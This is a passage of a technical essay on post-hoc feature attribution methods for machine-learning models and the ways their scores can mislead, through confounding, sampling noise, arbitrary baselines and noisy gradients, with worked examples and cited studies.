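# False explanations from post-hoc explanation methods: noise, spurious correlation, and correlation mistaken for cause

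## What post-hoc explanation methods compute

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It takes in a description of a case, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries in a patient's record, and returns a number, like a predicted price or a score for the label "cat". A modern neural network has so many fitted parameters that nobody can tell by reading them why one input got a high score and another a low one. People run post-hoc explanation methods after training to help explain these results. The methods leave the model unchanged and produce a much smaller object, usually a list of numbers that show how much each part of the input mattered.

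Given a trained model $f$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features, a feature attribution is a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature. In most methods, a positive score means that the feature raised the output and a negative score means that it lowered it. For an image, the scores can be drawn as a picture, called an attribution map or saliency map. Many methods also need a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image or the average case. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method rests on some choice of this sort, and that a score has meaning only relative to that choice.

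### The main methods

The simplest score is the slope of the model at the input:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This gradient is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers.

Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the value of the feature:

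$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

People who debug linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) treat the gradient multiplied by the feature's value as the natural counterpart for a deep network.

Both scores go wrong where the model is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both scores are zero, even though $x$ is the only feature there is and the output has gone from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

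$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in $f$. The scores of integrated gradients always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

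LIME does without gradients. All it requires is that one can run the model on new inputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model $g$ that solves

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on variations of $x$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to variations close to $x$, and $\Omega$ penalises the complexity of $g$. To explain the classification of a text, LIME deletes random sets of words, runs $f$ on each resulting copy, and fits a linear model that predicts $f$'s outputs from which words remain, using at most a fixed number of words. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

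Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to split a joint payoff among players. In the present use the features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are "known". Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

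The bracket is what feature $i$ adds once the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction in front is the probability that exactly those features come before $i$ in a random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount feature $i$ adds over all possible orders of revealing the features.

SHAP is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $v(S)$ as the expected output of the model given the features in $S$. With no features known, this is the average prediction $E[f]$, so the scores add up to $f(x) - E[f]$. They proved that among explanations that are sums of one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least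 as much as before. The theorem does not specify what it means for a feature to be unknown, so there are several versions of Shapley values. Exact computation needs $v$ for every subset of features, more than a million subsets when there are 20 features, so software usually samples or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through a neural network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output $f(x)$ as a stock of "relevance" and hand it down from each neuron $k$ to the neurons $i$ that feed it:

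$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to $k$. A neuron that supplied 60% of what went into $k$ receives 60% of $k$'s relevance. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues define the method by this conservation requirement and not by a single formula, so several redistribution rules qualify, and the one above needs a patch for the case where the denominator is zero.

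Permutation importance differs from everything above in that it concerns a whole data set and not one prediction. Leo Breiman introduced it with random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. One shuffles the values of feature $j$ among the cases, so that they no longer carry any information about the outcome, and records how much worse the model does. In the notation that Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*,

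$$FI_j = E\big[L\big(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j})\big)\big] - E\big[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\big]$$

with $Y$ the true outcome, $L$ the prediction error, $\tilde{X}_j$ the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ all the others. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the ratio of the two errors instead of the difference. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 that it makes no difference.

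### The same prediction, scored three ways

The model $f(a, b) = 2a + b$ is simple enough to understand without an explanation method. For the input $a = 3$, $b = 1$, it outputs 7. Both features average 1 in the data, so the average prediction is 3.

| Method | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | change in output per unit of the feature |
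| Gradient times input | 6 | 1 | parts of the output of 7, counted from zero |
| SHAP, independent features | 4 | 0 | parts of the move from the average of 3 up to 7 |

In the SHAP row, the prediction is 3 before any feature values are known. Learning that $a$ is 3 instead of its usual 1 raises the prediction by $2 \times (3 - 1) = 4$. Learning that $b$ is 1 changes nothing, because 1 is its usual value. The order in which the values are learned doesn't matter because the model is linear and the features are independent.

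The scores in the table are all correct, but each row measures something different. The last row gives $b$ a score of 0 because $b$ is at its average in this input, not because the model ignores it. Other methods can match different rows depending on their baseline. Integrated gradients gives (6, 1) from a baseline of (0, 0) and (4, 0) from a baseline of (1, 1). An unpenalised LIME fit gives the same two results, depending on whether a "removed" feature is set to zero or to its average. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output of 7 between $a$ and $b$ in the ratio 6 to 1. Permutation importance does not depend on the input (3, 1). If the true outcome is exactly $2a + b$, the error is squared error and both features have variance 1, then shuffling $a$ adds 8 to the error and shuffling $b$ adds 2.

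When features interact, attribution methods can give different results even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, consider $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is always the smaller along the straight line between the two points. Shapley values average over the orders in which the features can be raised, and they give each feature half the credit because the minimum rises only when the second feature is raised. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

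### Concepts and training examples

Single pixels are often too small a unit to be useful. Concept-based methods score how much a concept chosen by a person, such as "stripes", matters to a label, such as "zebra". The best-known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user collects images that show the concept and images that don't, runs both sets through the network, and finds the direction in one layer's activations that separates them. The score reflects how strongly the output for "zebra" responds to movement in that direction. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages this response over the images the network puts in the class and uses a t-test to compare it with the result for random images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which proposed TCAV, stresses that the user can choose the concept after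 training, using only a set of examples.

Other methods rank training examples instead of features. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) used influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to estimate, without retraining the model, how a prediction would change if one training example were weighted differently or removed. In the convention used by *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means the model would be expected to be less confident in its prediction without the example, and a negative score means it would be expected to be more confident. Researchers have since scaled the estimate up to large language models. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested several such approximations on pretraining data and found that the top-ranked examples were relevant on average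 but did not always have the property the experimenters were looking for.

### Confounders, colliders and interventions

None of the formulas above includes causal relationships, yet people often read the scores as causal effects. Distinguishing the scores from causal effects requires a few terms from causal inference, where variables are drawn as points with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

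In a causal graph of age, grey hair and heart disease, arrows run from age to each of the other two, but no arrow connects grey hair and heart disease. Age is a confounder that makes grey hair and heart disease correlate. A model could therefore predict heart disease from hair colour better than chance, even though grey hair doesn't cause heart disease.

Two independent causes can become correlated when we look only at cases with the same value of their shared effect, which is called a collider. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test. Carbohydrates and diabetes both raise the glucose reading, which in the paper's simplified formula is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates, plus 40 for a diabetic, plus noise. The paper assumes that breakfast and diabetes are independent in the population. But among patients whose reading is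 125, noise aside, a patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate can't be diabetic, because breakfast already accounts for the reading, and a patient who ate nothing must be. Within that group, eating more carbohydrates is correlated with not having diabetes only because everyone has the same reading.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the example from the first drawing, dyeing everyone's hair brown is an intervention, written $do(\text{hair} = \text{brown})$. Hair colour then no longer depends on age, so we delete the arrow from age to hair and leave the rest of the drawing alone. People whose hair we merely *observe* to be brown are younger than average and have less heart disease, but dyeing everyone's hair brown doesn't change the rate of heart disease.

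### What people want from the scores

People most often use these methods to check a model before trusting it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Fisher and colleagues wanted to know how much COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, relies on race and sex. They couldn't access the model, so they studied other models that predict its scores.

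The fault in the newsgroup case lay as much in the data as in the model, and explanations can be used specifically to find such faults. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis. This correlation is very hard to spot in the raw records but easy to spot if "patient ID" appears in the explanation. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find errors in data sets.

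Scientists, by contrast, want to learn about the process being modeled. Ewald and colleagues imagine a data scientist who fits a random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 features, including temperature, humidity and season. She wants to learn which features are associated with rentals, and uses the forest only as a stand-in for a process she can't inspect. Permutation importance and a second method, which refits the model without each feature in turn, rank the features differently, and she doesn't know which ranking to believe about the rentals.

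The last use of explanations is advice on what to change. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists options for recourse, debugging and learning about the data-generating process as purposes an explanation might serve. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions identifying targets for intervention. Suppose $2a + b$ is a credit score and the applicant at (3, 1) asks how to raise it. SHAP assigns $b$ a value of zero, but the gradient shows that raising $b$ by one unit adds one point to the score. Whether that increase would also make the applicant more likely to repay the loan depends on the effect of $do(b)$ in the applicant's life, which nobody can determine by computing more scores from $f$.

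## What makes an explanation false

A score is a number, and it becomes a statement only when someone interprets it, for example as "this feature matters." That statement can mean that the model's output depends on the feature (the model claim), that the feature's values are correlated with the outcome in the data (the association claim), or that changing the feature would change the outcome in the world (the causal claim).

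Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make each claim exact by defining what it would take for a feature $X_j$ *not* to matter:

$$f(x) = g(x_{-j}) \qquad\qquad Y \perp X_j \qquad\qquad P(Y \mid do(X_j = x)) = P(Y \mid do(X_j = x'))$$

The first condition is that the model can be written without the feature. The second is that the feature and the outcome $Y$ are statistically independent. The third is that $Y$ has the same distribution whatever value someone sets the feature to. The first condition doesn't involve data and the other two don't involve the model, so it would be surprising if all three were always true or false together.

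### Three claims, four features

An invented example shows how they differ. A model predicts the severity of a lung disease from a patient's file. Severity is the sum of three independent quantities: dust breathed at work, air pollution in the patient's home district, and inflammation. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

The file records the dust. It doesn't record the pollution, but everyone from the polluted district goes to the same hospital, which stamps a watermark on its scans, so the watermark (+1 if present, −1 if absent) stands in for pollution perfectly. A blood test measures inflammation, but the laboratory's temperature, also +1 or −1, adds itself to the reading. The file lists that temperature too. Finally, it holds an insurance form with a copy of the dust entry. The model is

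$$f = \text{dust} + \text{watermark} + \text{blood test} - \text{temperature}$$

It predicts severity perfectly and ignores the insurance form. The table shows what goes with a move from −1 to +1 in each feature.

| Feature | Change in the model's output, other inputs fixed | Difference in average severity between patients with +1 and with −1 | Change in severity if someone sets the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
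| Dust (a real cause) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Watermark (confounded) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Temperature (a suppressor) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance form (an ignored duplicate) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If a patient has +1 for everything, their blood test reads 2. For this patient, the version of SHAP that treats the features as independent assigns 1 to dust, 1 to the watermark, −1 to temperature, 0 to the insurance form and 2 to the blood test, which add up to the predicted severity of 3.

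All four scores are true as statements about the model. The score for dust is also true if someone takes it to show association with the disease or a cause of it. If someone takes the scores to show association, the score for temperature is a false positive attribution, which means it gives importance to a feature that lacks the property in question. The zero for the insurance form is a false negative attribution, because the form predicts severity as well as the dust entry does. If someone takes the scores to show causes, the zero for the form is correct, but the scores for temperature and the watermark are both false positives.

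Raskutti and colleagues separately define a second kind of association, in which a feature must add information about the outcome once all the other features are known. Temperature now qualifies, because it helps to work out how much of the blood reading is due to inflammation. The insurance form and the dust entry both fail, because each contains everything in the other. The dust entry therefore counts as irrelevant, even though it is a real cause and the model relies on it.

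Raskutti and colleagues prove that this conditional kind of relevance agrees with the model claim if the outcome is an exact function of the features, no feature is redundant, and some regularity conditions hold. They also prove that plain association agrees with causation if someone assigned the feature's values at random, as in a clinical trial, but patients are not assigned to polluted districts at random.

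### The dispute over correctness

Haufe and colleagues require explanation methods to have what they call the statistical association property: if a method gives a feature $x_j$ a (statistically significant) non-zero score $e_j$, then $x_j$ is associated with the prediction target $y$.

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Any non-zero score for the laboratory temperature is an error by this standard. Meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, so a score for the watermark meets it even though the watermark causes nothing.

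Their argument starts from how people use the scores. A radiologist who sees high importance on tissue unrelated to cancer may well reject the model, even if the model uses that tissue only to remove noise from a signal elsewhere. A regulator who finds a non-zero weight on sex in a hiring model can't tell whether the model uses sex to predict performance or to remove its influence from another feature. Both need to know how the data were generated, and a method that uses only $f$ can't provide that information.

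More generally, the same paper criticizes the field for building algorithms first and finding problems for them afterwards. It points out that nobody defined which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm serves as its own definition of importance. The paper proposes starting from what a particular person needs to know, turning that into a formal problem, and testing methods on artificial data for which the right answer is known. It acknowledges that this will produce several notions of correctness.

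I think the association requirement is too strong as a general test of truth, because it looks at features one at a time. Raskutti and colleagues give an example that shows the problem, though they use it for a different purpose. Two fair coins are flipped, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone is associated with the outcome, but the two together determine it, and turning over either coin always changes it. Under the association requirement, any non-zero score for either coin would be a mistake.

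Haufe and colleagues also mention a developer who wants to find and drop unused inputs. In the lung example, that developer needs to see a score for temperature, because without temperature as an input, even the best model would be off by 1 for half the patients.

Defenders of faithfulness draw the opposite conclusion from the same feature. Suppose the laboratory's thermometer gets stuck at +1. The model's predictions will be off by 2 for every patient whose blood the laboratory processed at −1, and an explanation that gave temperature no importance would hide the reason for these errors. On this view, an explanation should be judged only by how accurately it describes the model, and whether the model fits the world is a separate question.

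Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, want developers to assess faithfulness before anything else, since they can do so without involving users and need the result to make sense of any other problem. Their typology separates failures of the system from failures that arise when users draw inferences from an explanation. System failures come in two kinds:

- **Misleading explanations:** the model's prediction is wrong, or the explanation is unfaithful to the model.
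- **Contradictory explanations:** parts of one explanation conflict, similar cases get different explanations, or different methods disagree about the same case.

Explanations can contradict each other even when all of them are faithful. Methods can measure different things, as they did for $2a + b$, and if a model's behaviour changes abruptly, its explanations will too.

Faithfulness is hard to use as a complete definition of truth. Bove and colleagues treat methods with a closed formula, such as gradient-based ones, as faithful by design, so by this definition such a method can't give a false explanation, whatever it shows. Haufe and colleagues object to this circularity. Even the statement "the output depends on temperature" is ambiguous. If the laboratory itself warms up, the blood reading and the temperature entry rise together and the output doesn't change. The −2 in the table applies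 only when the temperature entry changes and the blood reading stays fixed.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of the Shapley value, one that breaks the correlations between known and unknown features and one that keeps them. They argue that the right choice depends on the use. In one test, they fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. The version that breaks correlations gave body mass index no credit. The version that keeps them gave it some because body mass index, like the insurance form, correlates with features the model does use.

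For a rejected loan applicant, Chen and colleagues prefer the version that is true to the model. They ranked each applicant's features by score, set up to ten of them to their average values in turn, and found that the predicted odds of default fell much faster when they used that version's ranking. For a biologist, they prefer the version that is true to the data. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes plus noise, and fitted a sparse linear model. That version, which keeps correlations, recovered more of the 40 genes.

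The loan result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, the score that is true to the model equals the change in output from setting a feature to its average, so the experiment checks the score against its own definition. The gene result is more informative, but the simulation had no unmeasured confounder. With one, an explanation true to the data would credit spurious features such as watermarks as well as causes. Choosing the type of explanation by its use also leaves out people who need both, such as an applicant who wants to get the loan and be able to repay it.

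In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Haufe, propose abandoning post-hoc explanation for end users. They argue that an explanation detailed enough to be faithful to a complex model is too complicated for its users to understand, so any explanation they can understand misrepresents the model. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias. They want experts to test and certify what systems do instead, much as doctors relied on trials of acetaminophen (paracetamol) without fully understanding how it works. They also propose work on the scientific foundations of AI, systems adapted to particular groups of users, and technical study of models for specialists.

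The paradox depends partly on how they define the terms. Their glossary describes the simpler, explanatory model as "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown", on the grounds that if it were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box. But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The model ignores the insurance form" is simple, true and useful, though it leaves out almost everything about the model. Certification also has a gap, because the lung model would pass any test on patients from its own region but fail when the hospital changed its stamp. A score on the watermark could warn someone before that happened.

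### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Suppose we settle for the model claim alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large group of methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, the scores can still fail to support it. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** as with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline.
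- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

Completeness needs a baseline, as *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows with a constant model. If the model always outputs 5, no feature affects the output and every score should be 0, but without a baseline the scores would have to add up to 5.

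There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the feature must be able to vary around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ordinary neural networks of moderate size are.

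Now let a user look at a feature's score and decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Specificity is the probability that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model in the class. The theorem says that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

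A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer gets 1 on one and 0 on the other. So in the worst case, no rule for reading the scores beats guessing.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. For example, with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Model A is $f(x) = x$. Model B climbs from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls with slope −1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$. Both get a score of 1, but increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

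The function that motivated integrated gradients is flat at the input being explained, so a small change in $x$ would not alter the output. The gradient of 0 describes that effect correctly, while the integrated-gradients score of 1 is false if read as a measure of that effect.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. The theorem shows that a score near zero isn't enough to establish this conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

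Because training may not pick the worst possible model, Bilodeau and colleagues also look at average performance. They prove that for models of the form $ax^n - x$, with a suitable baseline and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. To get the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at telling both which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was near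 chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because each feature was a single pixel and people usually ask about whole regions.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. A second lung model could use the insurance form instead of the dust entry and predict just as well, but a faithful ranking would put dust above the form for the first model and below it for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging the scores over many trained models restores stability but no longer gives a full ranking within each correlated group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for single features fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for scores for whole groups.

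The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues still allows post-hoc explanations to be informative in several cases. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient reliably indicates whether the output is sensitive to that feature. Extra knowledge about the model or its training can also make a score informative when the score alone would not be.

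The most general method is to run the model on many altered inputs instead of relying on the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in the pixels changes the output by more than 1%. This test detects over 90% of sensitive models and never flags an insensitive one. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features tested together.

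## Noise from the explanation method itself

The impossibility theorem is about exactly computed scores. Most scores from LIME and SHAP are estimates, and two runs of the same software on the same model and input can give different scores. Scores from deterministic methods can also change when the prediction hasn't, because they depend on how the data is encoded or on the model's slope at a single point.

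### Random sampling in LIME and SHAP

LIME draws new random variations of the input on every run. In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) call it unstable by design because this resampling can change the size or even the sign of a feature's coefficient from one run to the next. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, draws random sets of features to treat as known. It fills in the other features from a sample of background cases, then estimates the Shapley values from the model's outputs by weighted least squares.

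A simpler estimator, which averages a feature's contributions over $n$ random orders instead of all of them, shows how large the error can get. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.2, then after 100 orders the average has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.02$$

Suppose two features have true values of 0.05 and 0.03, and their estimates have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The estimated gap between them then has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.02 \approx 0.028$. About 24% of runs rank the weaker feature above the stronger one, because the gap falls below zero with probability $\Phi(-0.71) \approx 0.24$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Reducing that to 2.5% takes about 770 samples, since halving the error requires four times as many samples.

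The errors aren't quite independent, because the contributions add up to the same total in every order. An overestimate for one feature therefore means an underestimate for at least one other. With 12 features of equal variance, the average correlation between two errors is −1/11, which raises the 24% to about 25%. Fixing the random seed makes the software print the same ranking every time, but about a quarter of the possible seeds still give the wrong ranking.

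### The noise floor

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this kind of noise while testing whether rounding people's ages changes the explanations of a model that predicts their income. Patel trained a random forest on 32,561 people from a 1994 US census extract to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and then froze it. In six conditions, Patel replaced each person's real age with the midpoint of an age bin, using 3, 5 or 10 bins that were either equally wide or divided at quantiles of the ages in the training data. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in every condition, using 1,500 sets of features and three runs for KernelSHAP, and 5,000 variations and five runs for LIME.

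The control was to explain the original, unrounded data again with different random seeds. Only the random draws differ between two such runs, so the median change in the age score between them is the noise floor. The table gives the median change caused by rounding, divided by this noise floor.

| Age bins | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
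| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, quantile | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5, quantile | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, quantile | 2.4 | 0.10 |

After rounding, KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its usual variation between runs in all 6 conditions, while LIME's did so in only 2. LIME's score also changed in the other 4, and a study that hadn't measured the variation between runs would probably have reported those changes as an effect of rounding. A user who ran LIME once before the rounding and once after couldn't have distinguished an effect of rounding from that variation.

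A ratio below 1 means that the effect of rounding is smaller than the run-to-run noise. The effect may still be real, because Patel compared rounded and unrounded data at the same seed, which cancels much of the randomness, while the noise floor was measured across different seeds. LIME's ratio of 1.15 also drops below 1 when each score is expressed as a share of the total.

The 6 out of 6 result also doesn't mean that KernelSHAP is the less reliable method. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, rounding the age inside the model gives exactly the same result as explaining the original model after rounding the ages of both the person and the background cases. With three equally wide bins, everyone under 41.3 is treated as 29.2, so a 40-year-old's explanation should change.

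How much the noise matters depends on how people use the scores. At these settings, LIME's age score was about five times noisier than KernelSHAP's, after scaling both to shares of the total. The top three features were typically the same from run to run with either method, so someone who read only a shortlist would not have noticed the noise. But if a lender told a rejected applicant the size of the age score, another run would give a different number. The study covers one feature, one data set and one type of model, and it gave the two methods different budgets. With 12 features there are only 4,096 sets of features to try, so running all of them would have removed KernelSHAP's error from sampling sets.

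More samples would have solved only part of LIME's problem. Its linear model typically accounted for about 54% of the variation in the forest's outputs around the person. With more samples, LIME would estimate the best linear fit more precisely, but a linear fit still couldn't capture the forest's nonlinear behavior.

### The arbitrary reference point

Rerunning an explanation method can't expose an error that is the same every time. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found one such error, which comes from the choice of which input value counts as zero.

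The model $f(x) = 2x$ outputs 2 at $x = 1$. If 5 is added to every input value, the same case becomes $x' = 6$, and the equivalent model is $f'(x') = 2x' - 10$. The output and the slope are both still 2, but gradient times input rises from $2 \times 1 = 2$ to $2 \times 6 = 12$. The score rises by 10 because the method gives no score to the constant −10, which cancels the extra 10 in the model's output.

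Kindermans and colleagues compared explanations from two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The first took pixels from 0 to 1, and the second took pixels from −1 to 0, with the constants in its first layer adjusted so that both networks gave the same output for every image. Their gradient maps were identical, but their maps differed under gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, because black was defined as the lowest value in the data and so shifted with the pixels.

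They then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and corrected the constants to match. The network's outputs didn't change, but the checkerboard appeared in the integrated-gradients maps for every baseline they tried. A user would have concluded that the network's outputs depended on the checkerboard.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that a reliable method must satisfy input invariance: if a transformation of the data doesn't affect the model, it shouldn't affect the explanation. The integrated gradients score of 12 correctly measures the rise in output from −10 at $x' = 0$ to 2 at $x' = 6$. However, $x' = 0$ is the old $x = -5$, which may never occur in the data, so the score describes a comparison that nobody meant to make. It becomes false when someone reads it as the feature's share of the output of 2.

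One protection is to choose a baseline that still means the same thing after a change of units, such as the average patient. SHAP with background cases from the data therefore gives the same scores in both encodings. Kindermans and colleagues recommend normalising the data for a similar reason, though they warn that this doesn't protect against every transformation.

Zero can hide evidence even when everyone agrees on the encoding. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is stored as 0, gradient times input will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises the ball correctly. This is a false negative attribution, and integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same problem. For tables, Vascotto and colleagues consider it useful that a feature with value zero gets a score of zero. That is reasonable for a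 yes-or-no column where zero means that a category is absent, but in a photograph zero represents a colour.

### Why gradients look like noise

The plain gradient needs no baseline and no random draws, yet gradient maps of images are often covered in specks that seem to have nothing to do with the object. An invented function shows how this can happen:

$$f(x) = x + 0.01 \sin(1000x)$$

The output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so a plot of the function looks like a straight line. Its slope is $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. At $x = 0$ the slope is 11, which suggests that raising $x$ by 0.1 would raise the output by 1.1, but the output actually rises by about 0.095.

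Deep networks can have ripples of this kind because of how they are built. Most image classifiers use rectifiers, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A network of rectifiers is made of many linear pieces, and its slope jumps where two pieces meet. The slope at an input is a sum over all the paths through the network whose units are switched on. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) compare the slopes at two different inputs in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. In their analysis, a typical input switches on half the units in each layer, and only a quarter of the units are switched on by both inputs. They prove that the correlation between the two slopes is then $1/2^L$ for a unit $L$ layers from the output, which is less than 0.001 for ten layers. The slopes of a 24-layer network look like white noise when plotted over a fine grid of inputs.

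Networks with shortcuts that skip layers lose this correlation much more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$ if they also rescale their activations in the usual way. More importantly, the proofs concern untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect noisy maps, but it doesn't establish that shattering causes them in a trained classifier.

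Smilkov and colleagues give some direct evidence from a trained network. They moved an image in small steps towards a copy that looks the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The slope for a single pixel still fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest slope in the image. Their plot shows one pixel in one image, and they offer it in support of a conjecture.

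### What averaging can and cannot remove

Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradient maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

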